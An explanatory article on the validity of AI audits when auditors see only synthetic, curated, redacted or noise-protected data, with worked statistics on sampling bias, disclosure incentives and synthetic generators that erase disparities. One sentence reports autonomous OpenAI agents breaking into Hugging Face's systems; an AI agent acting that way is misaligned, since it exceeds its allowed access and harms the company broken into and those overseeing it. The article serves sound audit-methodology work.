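# Can AI audits be valid when auditors see only synthetic or curated data?

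## What is an AI audit, and why do auditors often see only part of the data?

An AI audit is a systematic evaluation of an AI system against a stated claim, rule or standard, done so that other people can rely on the result. A city may want to know whether a program that ranks job applicants treats men and women alike, or a hospital may want to know whether a diagnostic tool is as accurate as its maker advertises. The *auditee* is the developer or deployer of the system being audited. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares AI audits to fuel economy checks in the American car industry, where manufacturers publish figures and the Environmental Protection Agency checks them.

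Many of the tests that developers run on their own systems are called audits but give outsiders little reason to trust them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of whole AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that the audits resembled ordinary evaluations more than formal audits.

### Who audits, and with what access

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adopts a convention from older kinds of auditing that classifies audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or business partner of the company examines it, or hires someone to do so. For instance, a public body that buys face recognition software may have it checked for bias. A third-party auditor is not part of the company and is not paid by it to give a favourable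 opinion. The US Food and Drug Administration acts as a third-party auditor when it examines a medical AI tool before it goes on sale.

Sources differ on whether auditors paid by the company they examine are internal or external. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo yearly audits by independent auditors. Cen and Alur class these auditors as external, but *AI auditing* (2024) classes them as internal because they have a contract with the company. The terms of that contract, especially who chose the auditor and who can stop publication, therefore matter more than the label.

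Auditors also differ in how much of a system they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual terms. With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. *White-box access* lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). *Outside-the-box access* extends beyond the model to documents, code, training data, logs and staff. *Auditing AI* (Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car; an auditor with full access could also take the car apart.

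An auditor with complete white-box access to a hiring program still does not know who applied last month or what scores they got, because the weights do not record past decisions. That information is in the logs, which are full of applicants' personal data.

### What auditors get in place of the full record

An auditor who cannot access the full data works with a substitute. Substitutes differ in whether their records are real, how much detail the records keep, and who selected them.

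*Synthetic data* are artificial records that a statistical or machine-learning generator produces after being fitted to real ones. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) cites a 2016 audit of PredPol, a predictive policing program, in which Lum and Isaac combined police records with a synthetic population. A *constructed test case*, by contrast, describes a person the tester has invented, as a made-up CV does. The French non-profit La Quadrature du Net used such cases in 2023. It had neither data access nor query access to the family allowance fund's fraud detection algorithm, so it rebuilt the model from what it knew of the design and ran invented typical profiles through it.

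Other substitutes start from real records and discard something. *Aggregates* are totals without the individual cases behind them. When the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the tax administration's childcare benefit algorithm in 2021, it worked only from tables that counted the algorithm's right and wrong decisions for each group. That was still enough, as Zaccour and colleagues report, for the analysis to serve in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. *Redacted documents* have passages blacked out or removed. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated; OpenAI kept the right to redact any non-public information from their report, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

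In a *random sample*, chance decides which records are included. *Curated data* are records that the auditee has chosen, filtered or edited before the auditor sees them. The two can look identical to an auditor, because both consist of real records and both are smaller than the full dataset. A copyright lawsuit illustrates the difference, though it was not an audit. The New York Times and other plaintiffs wanted 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs* reported that these were to be drawn at random from the two years to November 2024. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI proposed to run a search and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. The magistrate judge refused. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become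 Evidence* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld the orders for the whole sample, with identifying details removed, on 5 January 2026, and that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs. The random sample lets the plaintiffs estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. They could have found examples in OpenAI's search results, but any estimate of frequency would have depended on how well OpenAI had searched.

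### Why companies and agencies hold data back

Much of the case for restricting auditors' access is sound. People tell AI systems things they would not tell a stranger, including an auditor. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), its public protest against the demand for logs, says ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users and lists credentials, payment information and sensitive conversations among what they share with it. European law also requires discretion. Cen and Alur note that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even regulators may handle personal data only in ways that are necessary and proportionate. The GDPR also makes data minimisation a goal, which means sharing no more data than a given analysis requires. A company that gave its auditor everything to comply with an audit law might therefore breach the GDPR.

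The risk of theft is another reason to limit what auditors see. Each copy of a sensitive file gives thieves another place to steal it from, and a small auditing firm may be easier to hack than the company it audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes an arrangement in which technical evaluators see model weights and security incident records only in clean rooms, with no outside network connection and no way to export data. That proposal is for a company's own audit function, and it would be odd to take less care with outside auditors.

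Queries alone can leak a lot of information, even when the developer withholds the files. According to Goyal and colleagues, a determined user with an ordinary query interface can infer features of the model's design, extract pieces of its training data, or *distil* the model by training an imitation on its answers. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues note that unlimited queries are, in theory, enough to reconstruct any trained model, and they suggest that a cap on the number might be appropriate. A cap protects the developer, but it also limits how many tests the auditor can run.

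Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty. A description of how a company trains its models may be worth more to a competitor than the models themselves, and the company has to trust the auditor not to share it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about such secrets.

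Some technical details are dangerous to share. Developers already withhold information about how their models might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and a precise description of a model's safeguards could help people defeat them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Frontier AI Auditing* and propose a full audit report for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, with a redacted or summarised version for everyone else. The danger they have in mind comes mostly from publication, so it is a weaker reason to withhold the details from auditors.

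The other reasons are similar. They are reasons to avoid careless disclosure, but they don't settle whether an auditor should see the data under strict conditions. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies routinely open sensitive files to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Several proposals for graded access to AI systems build on that experience.

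Restricting auditors' access also suits a company with something to hide. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues list scrutiny of company practices, alongside the loss of trade secrets, among the harms firms could suffer from opening their systems. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation can release poor data, take credit for its openness, and hide the disparities its system causes. Public bodies face the same temptation. The Dutch government refused a technical audit of SyRI, its welfare fraud detection system, and the British government never released further information about a biased immigration algorithm it abandoned in 2020. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

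An honest auditee and a dishonest one may cite the same privacy law and hand over the same kind of files, and the auditor cannot directly tell them apart without seeing what is missing. Limited data can also help the auditee after the audit by leaving the findings easier to dispute. When ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, the company behind COMPAS and several academics criticised ProPublica's methods. Zaccour and colleagues argue that such disputes stem largely from auditors' limited access and that better access would avoid them.

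### Two measures of fairness and two kinds of error

Many audits, including those that New York City requires every year for automated hiring tools, test whether a system favours one group over another. Auditors often use two simple measures. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. The *disparate impact ratio* is the lower rate divided by the higher rate.

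Suppose that a hiring program screens 200 men and 100 women, and recommends 100 of the men and 35 of the women for interview. The rates are 50% and 35%, so that

gap = 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15

ratio = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70

Auditors often compare the ratio with a threshold of 0.8, and this program's ratio is below it. The gap and the ratio can lead to different conclusions. Rates of 95% and 80% would give the same gap of 0.15 but a ratio of about 0.84, which is above the threshold. An auditor can't tell from either measure why the rates differ, and can't compute either one without knowing each applicant's group, which is the kind of information that privacy rules protect.

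An auditor who works from incomplete data can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* (Type 1 error) is a finding of a problem that does not exist, and a *missed problem* (Type 2 error) is a failure to find one that does. False alarms harm the auditee, while missed problems harm the people whom the system treats badly. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor begins with a presumption, as a court does, and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, an auditee benefits from supplying too little data to overturn that presumption, whatever its motives.

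### Validity, and the claim under test

Whether an audit is valid depends on three things, which researchers treat separately because an audit can pass on one and fail on another.

*Construct validity* concerns whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose the auditor of the hiring program reports a finding about "discrimination in hiring" but has counted only invitations to interview. The number may be correct but wrongly described, because the employer decides whom to hire later.

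An audit has *internal validity* if its result is right for the data the auditor saw. The term comes from experimental research, where it has a narrower meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) ties it to whether the treatment, rather than some other factor, produced the difference between two groups. An auditor must similarly rule out other explanations for a result, such as a coding error or values missing more often for women than for men.

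*External validity* concerns whether the result holds for real use, and restricted data threaten it more directly than the other kinds of validity. For example, the employer might drop 15 of the rejected women from its file before handing it over, saying their applications were incomplete. The auditor would then see 35 recommendations among 85 women, a rate of about 41%, and the ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.82. The program would appear to clear the line of 0.8. That result would be correct for the file but not for everyone who applied.

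It makes little sense to call a dataset valid or invalid without saying what claim it is meant to support. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses what it calls a claim-centred approach, in which one first states the claim and then asks whether the evidence supports it. For audits on restricted data, the most important distinction is between two kinds of claim.

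A *population claim* is about a rate or an average over all real uses of a system. Examples are that the hiring program recommends women at no less than 0.8 times the rate of men, or that a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. To support such a claim, an auditor needs evidence that represents all those uses, including the ones the auditor was not shown. An *existence claim* is that a system can behave in a certain way, and one authentic example proves it. For instance, a transcript of a chatbot explaining to a user how to make a nerve agent proves that the chatbot can do so, whether the transcript came from a random sample, a leak or the company's own selection.

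The denial of an existence claim is much harder to prove than the claim itself. "The chatbot never explains how to make a nerve agent" is a population claim that the rate of such explanations is zero. A thousand refusals that the developer selected prove that the chatbot can refuse, but they do not rule out a thousand other conversations in which it complied.

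## What can a sample prove, and what changes when the auditee chooses it?

Even an honest random sample leaves some doubt, which statisticians can measure. Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 of a chatbot's conversations at random and finds wrong medical advice in 20. The best estimate of the failure rate is 2%, but another 1,000 conversations would probably have given a slightly different figure. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. To calculate a 95% interval, the auditor takes the estimate and adds and subtracts about twice the standard error. For a rate p in n random cases, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Here it is 0.44 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. Over many such audits, about 95 in 100 intervals would contain the true rate.

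When an auditor samples conversations at random, the total number of conversations hardly matters. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares a random sample to a spoonful of soup, which is enough to judge a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it.

### The rule of three

The usual formula breaks down when the auditor finds no failures, because it then gives an interval of zero width, as if the system could never fail. A better approach starts from the chance of a clean sample. If the true failure rate is p, one random case is clean with probability 1 − p, and n random cases are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor can rule out any rate so high that a clean sample would have turned up less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

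(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If 300 random cases contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If 3,000 contain none, it is about one in 1,000.

Finding no failures in 3,000 cases does not rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. A system that failed that often would still show no failures in a sample that size about one time in 20, and a system that failed once in 2,000 cases would do so more than one time in five.

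That may be good enough for minor errors, but not for rare and severe harms. If a chatbot holds a million conversations a day and encourages a suicidal user in one out of 100,000, it does so ten times a day. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would miss the problem about 97% of the time, and the auditor would need 300,000 clean conversations to bring the upper bound down to one in 100,000. Even if none of the 20 million ChatGPT conversations that the court ordered OpenAI to hand over in the copyright case contained a particular failure, every ten billion logs could still contain about 1,500 instances of it. These figures also assume that the reader recognises every failure. If the reader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

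An auditor looking for rare harms therefore does better to search where they are likely than to rely on a random sample. Such a search can prove that a harm occurs, but not how often. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's real conversations with AI, drew 1,227 messages without regard to whether a good answer required memory of earlier conversations, and selected others because they seemed to require it. It calculated rates for ordinary traffic only from the 1,169 messages in the first group that could be scored, because rates from the two groups combined would not have described either one. It also records how each message was chosen, so readers can check the sampling as well as the results.

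### How a little selection spoils a large file

All of this depends on the records having been chosen at random, and a sample can stop being random if records are removed after the draw. In Italy's national research assessment, analysts drew a random sample of 9,199 articles, then discarded every article in one category, which left 7,598. *Errors and secret data in the Italian research assessment exercise* (2017) objected that outsiders could not tell how much this had biased the results, because the raw data were not released.

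Meng worked out exactly what determines the error in such cases. For any dataset, the difference between its average and the average of the whole population is

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

f is the share of the population that the dataset includes, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much the outcome varies between records. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a record's outcome and whether the dataset includes it. If records with good outcomes are more likely to be included than records with bad ones, ρ is positive and the dataset looks better than the population.

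The formula holds regardless of how anyone chose the data. Let R be 1 for each record in the population that is in the file and 0 for each record that is not. The error equals the covariance of R and the outcome, divided by f. That covariance is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives Meng's identity.

Suppose a chatbot has held a million conversations, half of which satisfied the user, and the developer gives an auditor 100,000 of them. Suppose also that ρ is 0.01, which most researchers would dismiss as no correlation. The error is then 0.01 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.015, so 51.5% of the conversations in the file are satisfactory. This takes very little favouritism, since the file contains 10.3% of all the satisfactory conversations and 9.7% of the others. An auditor who treated the file as a random sample would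 report a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points, about a fifth of the actual error.

Meng also converts such a file into the number of random records that would be equally accurate:

effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ² = (0.1 / 0.9) × 10,000 ≈ 1,111

The 100,000 records are worth about 1,100 random ones. Asking for more records of the same kind would help little. If ρ were 0.05, a file covering half of the population would be worth no more than 400 random records, even if it contained many millions.

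Meng's example is the American presidential election of 2016. About 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, had told surveys how they meant to vote. Supporters of Donald Trump were slightly less likely to report their choice. The correlation ρ between supporting him and reporting a choice was only about −0.005, but it made the 2.3 million answers no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Relative to a random sample of the same size, the error was larger in states with more voters, because for a given ρ this relative error grows with the square root of the population. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a misleading result.

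An auditor cannot work out ρ from the file, because every record in it has the same value of R and a correlation requires variation. Meng could calculate it for 2016 because the election revealed the true vote. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) likewise needed benchmarks from outside the survey it examined, and warned that errors in either source would carry over into the estimate. An auditor of a lender might find a benchmark in the totals the lender reports to its regulator, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for a chatbot's harmful answers.

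The identity also leaves out every survey error except sampling bias, as *Big data, big problems* (2021) pointed out in a reply to researchers who had applied it to surveys about COVID-19 vaccines. Meng states a similar condition, that the recorded values can be trusted. If an auditee changes records as well as choosing them, ρ does not capture the error those changes introduce.

In most of Meng's examples, people chose whether to answer and did not intend to deceive anyone. An auditee determined to deceive can make a sample far more misleading. The developer in the example could fill the file with 100,000 satisfactory conversations. The correlation would then be one third, the highest value possible here, and the whole file would be only as informative as one random record.

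### A lender with 1,000 missing refusals

An auditee need not pick records one by one to get this effect, since a code in a database can do the work. Suppose a lender uses an AI system to decide on 5,000 applications from each of two groups. It approves 3,000 applicants in the first group, or 60%, and 2,250 in the second, or 45%. The disparate impact ratio is 0.75, below the usual threshold of 0.8. Now suppose that the lender's staff have entered 1,000 of the refused applicants in the second group as "withdrawn", and that the lender leaves withdrawn applications out of the auditor's file. The auditor calculates

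second group's rate = 2,250 / 4,000 = 56.25%

ratio = 0.5625 / 0.60 = 0.94

and concludes that the lender passes comfortably. Leaving out 313 refusals would have been enough to reach 0.8. A confidence interval gives no warning, because the one for the second group runs from about 54.7% to 57.8% and comes nowhere near the true 45%. By Meng's formula, ρ is about 0.45 and the 4,000 records are worth about 20 random ones.

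The lender may not have meant to deceive anyone. Perhaps its staff enter "withdrawn" whenever an applicant stops replying, even after a refusal. If the 1,000 people really had withdrawn before any decision, leaving them out would have been correct and 56.25% would have been the right rate, but the auditor would have received the same file.

Suppose the auditor learns that 1,000 decisions are missing, but not what they were. The economist Charles Manski is known for handling such gaps by calculating the result under the most extreme assumptions about the missing cases and claiming only that the truth lies between them. If the lender refused all 1,000, the second group's rate is 2,250/5,000, or 45%. If it approved them all, the rate is 3,250/5,000, or 65%. The ratio therefore lies between 0.75 and 1.08, a range that is correct but too wide to show whether the lender meets the threshold. An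 auditor who does not know about the missing decisions wrongly reports a rate of 56.25% for the second group.

The range is 20 percentage points wide because 20% of the group's files are missing. Further analysis of the other 4,000 won't narrow it, but examining some of the missing files will. If the auditor opened 100 of them at random and found only refusals, the rule of three would put the share of approvals among the 1,000 below about 3%, or 30 people. The second group's rate would then lie between 45% and 45.6%, and the ratio would be at most 0.76, which would settle the question that the lender's 4,000 files left open.

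### Can auditors treat silence as bad news?

An auditor who cannot open the missing files could assume the worst about them. Two economics papers, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), give reasons to think that companies would then disclose everything voluntarily.

If ten lenders each know their own disparate impact ratio and can prove it at no cost, all but the worst have a reason to disclose it. While none of them does, the public assumes that each is about average. This underrates the fairest lender, so it publishes its ratio. The average of the other nine is now lower, so the second fairest publishes too, and this continues until only the worst lender has not disclosed. The public can then infer that it is the worst. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

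Milgrom modelled selective disclosure as a game of persuasion, in which a salesman tries to influence a buyer, or a regulated firm a regulator. The salesman holds several pieces of data and may conceal any of them, but may not misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer's best policy is to assume the worst about it, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. In the lender's case, the auditor would count all 1,000 missing decisions as refusals and report a ratio of 0.75. That figure is correct if they were refusals. If the applicants withdrew, the lender has a strong incentive to produce the files that prove it.

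Real markets often fail to unravel into full disclosure. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, note that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones keep quiet, and that restaurants did not usually publish their hygiene reports until regulation compelled them. They list eight assumptions behind the basic argument, including four that fit AI audits badly: quality has a single, well-defined dimension, sellers know their own quality, disclosure is free, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

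The most serious problem is detecting what was withheld. An auditor can't hold 1,000 missing applications against a lender without knowing they exist. In lending and hiring, an auditor can at least find this out, because applicants know they applied and the company has some total to check the records against. An outsider would find it much harder to learn how many internal tests a developer ran on a model before choosing which results to show. Another version of Milgrom's game, in which the interested party reports the data most favourable to its case and withholds the rest, seems to describe such a developer better.

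Disclosure also has drawbacks, including the privacy and security risks that make companies cautious. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some threshold of quality will disclose. The companies that stay silent then include decent ones as well as bad ones. An auditor who treated every refusal as an admission of guilt would condemn some companies that stayed silent only to avoid the drawbacks of disclosure.

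Many developers do not know how well their own systems perform. *Certification Design with Common Values* describes a result that Dye published in 1985: if some sellers are uninformed about their own quality, disclosure remains partial, because buyers cannot tell sellers who are hiding bad news from sellers who have no news. AI developers can credibly claim to be uninformed because, by the rule of three, a company that has checked 3,000 conversations cannot tell whether its chatbot fails once in 100,000. Forcing companies to disclose whatever they find could make matters worse. Dranove and Jin report the argument that sellers may then collect less information, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects. Similarly, a lender that never records its applicants' ethnic group has no measured disparity to disclose.

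The audience cannot be counted on to be sceptical, either. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. People who rely on AI audits get little such feedback, since they seldom learn the true failure rate. An auditor who begins by presuming that the system complies, as in the hypothesis test that Cen and Alur describe, does the opposite of what unravelling requires.

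A regulator could partly correct for this by requiring auditors to count every record that is missing without explanation as a failure. Auditors would need a reliable count of the records that should exist, but disclosing that count would reveal much less than disclosing the records themselves. The rule would suit lenders and employers better than chatbot developers, for whom the relevant total may be every conversation or every test.

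### When a chosen sample is better than a random one

One surprising argument favours letting the auditee choose the sample. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) asked whether an examiner learns more from questions picked at random or from those a candidate chooses from a larger batch. In their model, an evaluator sees either n random results or the n highest of a larger number, k. In the second case, the evaluator knows k and knows that an interested party made the selection.

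Suppose each test score of an AI model equals the model's true ability plus normally distributed noise (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten scores is on average 1.54 points too high. An evaluator who knows this can subtract 1.54, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of only about 0.59, because very high values are so rare under a bell curve that the best of ten tends to fall in a narrow range. The best score is therefore more informative than a random one. With exponential noise, which produces very high values more often, the best of ten has a standard deviation of about 1.24 and is less informative than a random score. Di Tillio and colleagues proved that selecting the highest results always helps the evaluator when the noise is normal and always harms the evaluator when it is exponential.

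The comparison is between samples of the same size. An evaluator who saw all ten scores would be at least as well informed as one who saw only the best, so the result doesn't justify withholding the other nine. An auditor with limited time could use it to justify accepting the auditee's best cases, if the auditor could be sure how many cases the auditee chose from.

In an AI audit, the auditor often doesn't know how many scores the auditee chose from. The best of 100 scores is about 2.5 points too high on average, so an auditor who assumes there were ten and subtracts 1.54 will still overrate the model by almost a point. In an earlier version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) found that uncertainty about this number tends to hurt the evaluator, though a selected sample can still be better than a random one. They even found cases in which selection helps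 an evaluator who doesn't suspect it, notably when the evaluator is strongly inclined to reject at the start, unlike an auditor who presumes compliance.

How the auditee selects results also matters. With normal noise, the evaluator gains from seeing the highest n of k results but loses from *truncation*, in which only results on one side of a cut-off appear. For example, a company might delete every test score below some minimum.

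Many audits also use outcomes with only two values, such as approved or refused, safe or harmful, which violate an assumption of the 2018 model. In the normal case, the evaluator learns something from how high the best score is, but with two-valued outcomes every pass looks the same. A developer who picks the best 100 of 10,000 conversations can show 100 safe ones whether the chatbot fails in one conversation in a thousand or in half of them. The auditor cannot tell these two chatbots apart, even knowing exactly how the developer chose.

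## Do audits on synthetic or privacy-protected data give the right answer?

Zaccour and colleagues note that the consulting firm Deloitte and the non-profit Algorithm Audit both present synthetic data as an auditing tool. A generator produces every record in a synthetic dataset, so the auditee has not picked out favourable ones. The dataset has the same columns as the real one, so an auditor can run the same calculations on it. Those calculations give the right answer only if the generator kept the patterns that the audit measures.

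Generators also copy the faults in their source data. A perfect generator fitted to the lender's file with 1,000 missing refusals would reproduce that file's 56% approval rate, not the true 45%. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, a 2026 review, warns more generally that faithful generation from biased data reproduces the bias.

### How a generator can lose a disparity

A *copula* model treats the columns separately from the links between them. It converts every column to a common scale, measures the correlations, draws new rows with the same correlations and converts them back to the original scales. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. One produces artificial records, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. CTGAN is a common version for tables. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which each column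 depends directly on only a few others, as income might depend on age and education. PrivBayes builds such a network and adds noise to protect privacy. Language models can also write table rows as text, and *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (Liu, Deho and colleagues, 2025) included a small language model in its comparison of generators.

Every synthetic data generator has to model some links between columns and ignore others, because few datasets have enough records to show how common each combination of values is. Just twenty yes-or-no columns allow more than a million combinations. A fairness audit needs the generator to preserve the links between a person's group, the features that the system uses and the outcome.

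In the hiring example, the program recommended 100 of 200 men and 35 of 100 women, a gap of 15 percentage points. A generator that modelled each column separately would keep the real data's share of women (a third) and overall recommendation rate (45%). But in the synthetic data, 45% of men and 45% of women would have a recommendation, so the gap would disappear.

Better generators keep some of the links, which can shrink a gap without removing it. Suppose that 40 of the men and 40 of the women have taken a career break. The program recommends a quarter of these people, whatever their sex. Among the others, it recommends 90 of 160 men but only 25 of 60 women. A Bayesian network might link sex to career breaks, and career breaks to recommendations, but have no direct link between sex and recommendations. Everyone without a break would then have the same chance of a recommendation, 115 in 220,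 or 52.3%. In the synthetic file,

men's rate = 0.8 × 52.3% + 0.2 × 25% = 46.8%

women's rate = 0.6 × 52.3% + 0.4 × 25% = 41.4%

ratio = 41.4 / 46.8 = 0.88

The real ratio is 0.70. The synthetic file keeps only the part of the disparity that career breaks explain. It loses the program's unequal treatment of men and women with the same history, which is what an auditor would most want to find.

A larger synthetic file would not help, because every record would come from the same network. With a million records, the auditor would get a very narrow confidence interval around 0.88. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) warns that analysts who treat synthetic records as real observations can reach invalid conclusions.

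### Differential privacy and its price

Synthetic records can still expose private information, because a generator can memorise some of its source data and leak it (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026, *Where to Intervene?*). Many generators therefore add random noise to meet a standard called *differential privacy*, which limits how much a release can reveal about any one person.

Imagine two datasets that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M satisfies the standard if, for every set S of possible results,

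P[M(first dataset) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(second dataset) is in S]

The number ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000 times, which gives very little protection. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.01 and 0.1 as typical values but notes that budgets go up to 10 in practice, and that Apple reports using 4 or 8. An auditor can't weaken the guarantee by running more calculations on the released data.

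The usual way to protect a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, with a standard deviation of √2/ε. If the employer published the number of women recommended with noise set at ε = 1, the standard deviation would be 1.4, and the published figure would probably lie between 33 and 37. At ε = 0.05, the standard deviation would be 28, and the figure would be useless. In a group of 10,000 women, however, an error of 28 would change the recommendation rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Because the noise does not grow with the group, it distorts audits of small groups the most.

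Auditors can correct for some kinds of noise because they know how it arose. In *randomised response*, a technique that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use, chance decides whether each answer in the file is true. Suppose that each applicant's recorded outcome is correct with probability 3/4 and reversed with probability 1/4, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. If the program really recommended 35% of women, the file would show about 42.5%. The auditor can work backwards:

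(0.425 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.35

The correction makes the margin of error about twice as wide. An auditor cannot make a similar correction for a link that a generator has dropped, because nothing in the synthetic file shows how strong the link was.

### What happens when auditors get less than the full data

Zaccour and colleagues compared several kinds of restricted data in simulated audits. They trained one model on records of 25,835 people to predict whether people leaving prison on parole in the state of Georgia would reoffend within three years. They trained another on 221,702 survey records to predict which low-income residents of New York State had public health insurance. They set aside 30% of each dataset for the auditor, measured racial disparities on that full 30%, and treated the resulting 95% interval as the right answer. Then they degraded the auditor's data and measured again.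 They repeated this process over 100 random splits.

They simulated three levels of access. In the first, the auditor received only *confusion matrices*, which count a model's right and wrong predictions for each group. In the second, the auditor had individual records and either the model's predictions or the ability to query it. In the third, the auditor had individual records but no predictions, and had to rebuild the model from knowledge of its type and settings.

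For the parole model, the main measure was the demographic parity gap. For the insurance model, it was the *average odds difference*, which averages the gaps between the groups in false positive rate and true positive rate. Zaccour and colleagues recorded what share of the degraded estimates fell inside the interval from the full data. They also checked whether the auditor would reach the right conclusion, looking for false alarms, missed problems, and *reverse errors*, in which the auditor finds bias against the wrong group.

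Both models had fairly small racial disparities, so the researchers made high-disparity versions by changing the group labels. They reassigned 95% of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group and the rest to the other group. In real data, race is linked to income, neighbourhood and much else, and a generator might learn a disparity through any of these links. After the relabelling, group was linked to the other columns mainly through the prediction. The high-disparity results may therefore exaggerate how badly generators would reproduce real discrimination, and the versions with the original labels are better evidence.

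**Small samples.** When the true gap for the parole model was −0.07, a disadvantage for Black people, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records gave the wrong sign, as did 25% of samples of 500. The ordinary formula predicts only about 1% for samples of 1,000, because the standard error for two groups of these proportions is at most 3.2 percentage points. Part of the difference may come from the simulation's method, which added variation by resampling each sample. Small groups are a problem even without this added variation. With 100 people in each group and rates near 50%, a gap has to reach about 14 points before a 95% interval excludes zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis, calls the range in which a group is too small for any conclusion a "no-power zone".

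**Missing columns.** If a file already contains the model's predictions, removing other columns does not change the parity gap. Missing columns can distort the estimate when the auditor has to run the model on incomplete records. The insurance model relied on many columns, and estimates became unreliable once two or three of the least important were missing. The parole model relied on a few strong predictors, and five to seven weak ones could be missing before estimates became unreliable. In the high-disparity cases, missing columns pushed the estimates towards zero, and losing a main predictor could hide the disparity altogether. An auditor who does not know which columns the model uses cannot tell that one is missing.

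**Missing values.** Zaccour and colleagues also deleted values from the five most important columns, but only for the disadvantaged group. With 1% of the values deleted, 72% of estimates still fell inside the right interval when auditors had the predictions or could query the model, compared with 25% when auditors had to rebuild the model. Missing values created an apparent disparity where the groups were equal and made a large disparity look somewhat smaller, so an auditor can't assume that gaps in the data always favour the auditee.

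At equal sample sizes, the rebuilt models gave results about as reliably as the originals did. But rebuilding uses up most of the auditor's records and requires accurate information about the model's design, which an uncooperative company is unlikely to supply.

Differentially private confusion matrices, which add noise to the totals, did much better. With all of the auditor's records and ε = 0.5, every estimate fell inside the right interval for both models. At ε = 0.05, 63% to 99% did. With 1,000 records, only 20% to 65% did, even at ε = 1. Most of that loss must come from the small sample, because at ε = 1 the noise amounts to one or two people in each cell. Zaccour and colleagues judged that privacy budgets (ε) of 0.5 or more were unlikely to mislead an auditor about the existence or direction of a disparity, even at this sample size.

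Auditors can use these totals to answer only the questions that someone thought of beforehand. An auditor who has approval counts by race cannot check whether the disparity is worse for older women, or whether one column explains it. The auditor also has to trust that the auditee counted correctly before adding the noise.

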